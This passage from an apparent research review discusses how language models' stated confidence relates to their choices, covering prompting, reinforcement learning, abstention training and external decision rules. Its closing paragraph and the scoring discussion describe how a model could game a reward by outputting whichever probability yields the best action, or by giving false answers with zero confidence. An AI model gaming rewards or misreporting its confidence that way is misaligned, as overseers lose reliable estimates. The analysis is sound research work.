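Pal and colleagues repeated their experiment in which a user challenges a model's answer, with one of three instructions added to the prompt. The model was instructed either to stick to beliefs it was confident in and be flexible about the others, to end its reply with its confidence as a percentage, or to give a short answer without step-by-step reasoning. They tested the three open models and measured the change in the consistency score, which runs from −1 to +1.

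| Added instruction | Change in score, sampling | Change in score, log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stick to confident beliefs | +0.120 | +0.056 |
| State a confidence | +0.192 | +0.009 |
| Answer briefly | +0.097 | +0.019 |

Asking for a percentage raised the average score to about 0.80, from 0.61 with sampling. Once the figure is in the conversation, the model can use it when the user objects. The increase suggests that the models had some information about their uncertainty that they weren't using when they decided whether to back down.

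The evidence for this is weaker than the largest figure suggests. The instruction to be brief doesn't mention confidence, yet it produced a gain half as large, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with confidence. The gain from stating a percentage almost disappears when log-probabilities are the measure. A model that has just written "95%" may also stand by its answer because backing down would fit badly with that text, whether or not the figure reflects anything it had registered earlier.

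*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested a similar change on decisions with stated costs. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimated a probability and then made a choice, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. It classified a new case using a table of past ones, used a short weather description to decide whether to issue a hail warning, and used a clinical note to decide whether to send a patient for further tests for a respiratory infection. In all three tasks, the model made better choices when its estimate was in the same conversation. The estimates were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must have come from how the model used them. Including an estimate in the prompt can help the model act on it, but doesn't make a bad estimate more accurate.

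### Rewarding results

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change how Gemma 2 plays the button game. On each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and pressed a button. Training made the reasoning and presses that had led to high rewards more likely, and penalised replies that didn't contain a valid press. The researchers drew the games from a pool of 512 to keep the model from memorising which buttons gave high rewards.

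After 30,000 updates, the share of available buttons that the version with two billion parameters tried had risen by 12 percentage points. When its record contained up to ten repetitions of the most frequent press, the share of presses that repeated it again fell from 70% to 35%, though this share stayed high when there were many more repetitions. Giving the model an extra point during training each time it tried a new button raised the share of buttons it explored from 50% to 70%. Much of the failure to explore was therefore a habit that a direct reward could change.

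Reasoning was essential to this training. Without it, the trained model barely matched an untrained one that reasoned before each press. Doubling the reasoning limit from 256 tokens to 512 let the two-billion-parameter model match a trained nine-billion-parameter model.

According to the paper, this training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But the researchers measured that gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model before any such training, and they give no figure for afterwards. Better play alone doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because a model can learn to press the right buttons without learning to work out which ones they are. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate the UCB rule, which favours buttons the player has rarely tried. Some examples included the rule's calculations and others contained only the presses. Both kinds of training produced play about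 as good as the rule's own.

*PaperGuide* measured the gap with and without training. The method trains a model to answer questions about scientific papers by searching through them. Small models often repeat a search that has already failed, even after working out that the answer must be somewhere else. To prevent this, the model first writes a short plan and then carries it out. Training rewards the actions if the final answer is right. It rewards the plan separately, also only if the answer is right, and that reward depends on the probability the model assigned to the plan's wording.

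The researchers then gave the model a version of the button game with three buttons. The share of correct reasoning that led to the correct press was 50.3%, compared with 41.6% for the original Qwen 2.5 7B. It is surprising that training on scientific papers had any effect on a button game. But the percentages hide something, which is easier to see as shares of all steps:

| Model | Correct reasoning, correct press | Correct reasoning, wrong press |
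|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| After PaperGuide training | 8.3% | 8.2% |

The trained model still worked out the right button and then pressed a different one about as often as before. Its rate improved because it reasoned correctly on a few more steps and pressed the right button on more of them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the trained model had learned from worked examples as well as from the new rewards.

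### Training a model to hold back

Aggarwal tried to train a model to decline when an outcome is unpredictable. In the earlier experiment, frontier models often forecast unpredictable price movements when the prompt contained a panel of market indicators. Aggarwal fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, with reasoning that led to either an answer or a refusal. Half of the unpredictable cases included an impressive but useless panel of figures. Aggarwal paired these with cases where the panel did determine the answer, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing whenever it saw a panel.

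The trained model gave no forecasts on the original 40 market cases, with or without the panel, while the frontier models had given one 54.0% of the time with the full panel. With so few cases, the trained model's true rate could still be as high as 9%. When the prompt included two past prices, it asked to search the web in 27 of the 40 cases instead of declining, although no search can reveal a future price. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies reduced this to one case.

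A much cruder rule could produce similar results. Aggarwal also tested the model on questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. In these sets, every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did, so a model that declined every question containing "will" would have got a perfect score.

To rule this out, Aggarwal wrote 240 questions in which the word "will" didn't indicate whether the model could know the answer. One asks whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, which the model can work out. Another asks about the result of a die that someone has already rolled and covered. The trained model declined none of the 48 answerable questions about the future and all 54 of the unanswerable ones about the present. So it wasn't just reacting to "will", at least on questions like those in its training. But Aggarwal acknowledges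 that the unanswerable questions often contain words such as "fair", "hidden" or "covered". A model could pass both tests by relying on those words for dice and on "will" for markets.

The training was also fragile. With one prompt format, the model was asked only for a decision and a probability, and it wrote no reasoning in any of its 288 replies. Aggarwal scored each run as the percentage of unpredictable questions the model declined minus the percentage of answerable ones it declined.

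| Training run (540 cases) | Format | Cryptocurrency | Sport | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | With reasoning | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Main run | Without reasoning | 54 | 4 | −8 |
| Second repeat | With reasoning | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Second repeat | Without reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The failure isn't inevitable, since another run of the same training kept most of its score without reasoning. When these models should have declined, they mostly asked for a pointless search and did not go back to forecasting. Models committed frequently again only in two of the four runs that Aggarwal trained on a slightly smaller set of 516 cases. In one of those two, the model gave a definite probability for all 48 of the unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions with the fullest panel.

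Of the two formats in the table, only the one without reasoning offered a search tool, which may explain some of the difference. But the tool can't easily explain why accuracy on the *answerable* questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. Most likely, the model had learned a way of reasoning about whether a question has a knowable answer, and couldn't apply it without writing it out.

The model was also overconfident. In the format without reasoning, it was right on 57% of the answerable questions it committed to, but its average stated confidence was 84%. The training examples used only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no, so the model had no examples of moderate confidence to imitate. Aggarwal had taught the model to hold back, but probably made it worse at reporting how sure it was.

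### Rewarding estimates and rewarding choices

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model gains nothing by admitting doubt. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had models state a confidence q along with each answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

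p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when q equals p, as with the payments economists use to elicit beliefs. It is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scores don't preserve that second incentive. If developers replaced the squared error with a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would score higher by giving an obviously false answer and stating a confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

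Damani and colleagues found that their reward made models much better calibrated than the usual reward did, without making them less accurate. But their reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so it doesn't encourage a model to search, abstain or bet in line with that confidence.

Kalai and colleagues proposed stated penalties for wrong answers on benchmarks. If developers used these penalties in training, they would shape the model's choices more than its reports of confidence. When the penalty is set to match a stated threshold, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above that threshold. To score well at many thresholds, the model has to decide whether to answer based on its chance of being right, but it never has to report that chance.

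*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared the two approaches by training four versions of Qwen3-8B. The first got more reward the closer its stated probability was to the correct one. The second got more reward for better choices under nine pairs of stated costs. The third trained on both kinds of example separately. The fourth stated a probability and then made a choice in the same conversation. It got one reward for an accurate probability and another for a choice that fitted the probability it had stated, even if that probability was wrong.

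These are the changes on the hail task. Regret is measured as a share of the cost of the worse of the two possible errors. Belief loss is the part of regret that comes from inaccurate probabilities.

| What training rewarded | Belief loss | Regret, choice in separate conversation | Regret, choice in same conversation | Choices that fit the stated probability, separate conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
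| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 | −16 points |
| Good choices | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 | −12 points |
| Both, on separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 | 0 |
| Accurate probabilities, then choices that fit them | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 | −33 points |

Rewarding a small model for accurate probabilities made its estimates much better but hardly improved the choices it made in a separate conversation. Those choices also fit its stated probabilities less often, because the probabilities had changed but most of the choices hadn't. If both had come from a single credence, correcting it should have improved both, so the model's estimates and choices seem to have had partly separate sources. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this is less true of stronger models.

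Rewarding good choices had the reverse effect. The model got much better at deciding when to issue a warning, but only slightly better at saying how likely hail was. It had become more rational judged by its choices, but those choices fitted its stated probabilities less well, so its belief-action gap had widened.

The fourth version targeted the gap most directly, by rewarding choices that fitted the model's own estimates. It worked well when the model had just written the estimate down. When the choice was made in a separate conversation, regret barely fell and a third fewer of all choices fitted the stated probabilities than before. The model had learned to follow a number in the conversation, and this didn't carry over to cases where it had to form the estimate itself.

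Training on both kinds of example separately was the most dependable method. It reduced regret on all three tasks, in both formats. It also made choices in separate conversations fit the stated probabilities more often, by 17 points for the tables of past cases and 16 for the clinical notes. The benefits extended to costs that weren't in the training data and, on the clinical task, to a version with a third option of deferring the decision. Llama 3.1 8B showed broadly the same pattern.

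The rewards for accurate probabilities and for good choices required the correct probability, which the researchers could calculate because the cases came from statistical models. Only the reward for choices that fitted the model's own estimate did not. Outside such tasks, developers usually learn only the outcome. Rewards based on outcomes would favour the same estimates and choices on average, but would be much noisier. A model that rightly gives hail a 10% chance would still lose points on the one day in ten when it hails.

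### Making the choice outside the model

If a model estimates probabilities well but chooses badly, ordinary software can make the choice instead. A person specifies in advance how bad each action would be under each outcome. The model gives a probability for each outcome, and the program takes the action with the smallest expected loss.

Suppose an airport wants to protect parked aircraft from hail, and its managers have agreed on these invented losses:

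| Action | Loss if it hails | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90 | 0 |
| Put a crew on standby | 40 | 5 |
| Move the aircraft indoors | 10 | 25 |

If the model puts the chance of hail at 20%, doing nothing loses 18 on average, standby loses 12 and moving the aircraft loses 22, so the program calls in the crew. It would do nothing if the chance were below about 9% and move the aircraft if it were above 40%. If moving aircraft becomes cheaper, the managers can change the table without retraining the model.

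This arrangement ensures that the choice depends on the stated probability, the intended losses and a sound decision rule, but it doesn't improve the probability itself. If the evidence supports a 50% chance of hail, standby loses 22.5 on average and moving the aircraft loses 17.5, so choosing standby loses the airport an extra 5 on average on each such day. Overconfidence is also why Wang and colleagues' models scored below zero on their exam at high penalties under a rule of this kind.

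We can estimate how much such a rule would help from the regret figures in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A system that always follows the stated probability has a regret equal to the belief loss. For the hardest tables of past cases, those with five features, the averages are:

| Model | Regret from its own choices | Regret with an outside rule |
|---|---|---|
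| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.016 | 0.026 |

The rule would help most with models that choose without reasoning. It would make Gemini 3.5 Flash's choices worse, because they were better than choices based on its stated probabilities would have been. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, since each stated probability was an average of five replies.

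An outside rule ignores anything that influences a model's choices but doesn't appear in its stated probabilities. That could lead to worse decisions in medicine, where models' diagnoses contained information about who was sick that their probabilities left out. It would also discard most of what Qwen3-8B learned about hail when training rewarded only its choices. The rule is much better suited to the model whose training rewarded accurate probabilities, which had good estimates but made little use of them.

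Someone must also list the actions and outcomes in advance and assign a number to every combination. This is feasible for deciding whether to issue a warning, run a search or withhold an answer. It is much harder for an agent repairing software, because there are countless possible edits and each one affects what the agent can do next. The program would need probabilities for the results of whole sequences of actions, and the model's estimates of its success at long tasks are among its least accurate.

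Finally, developers would have to be careful when training a model inside such a system. Suppose they reward it according to how well the airport's decisions turn out. Any probability above 40% leads the program to move the aircraft, so the model earns the same reward for outputting 45% as for 99%. It could learn to output whichever number leads to the best action instead of a reliable estimate of the chance of hail. If the managers then changed the losses, the program would be using a number that had been useful only under the old ones. Rewarding the probability separately with a proper score would reduce this problem.
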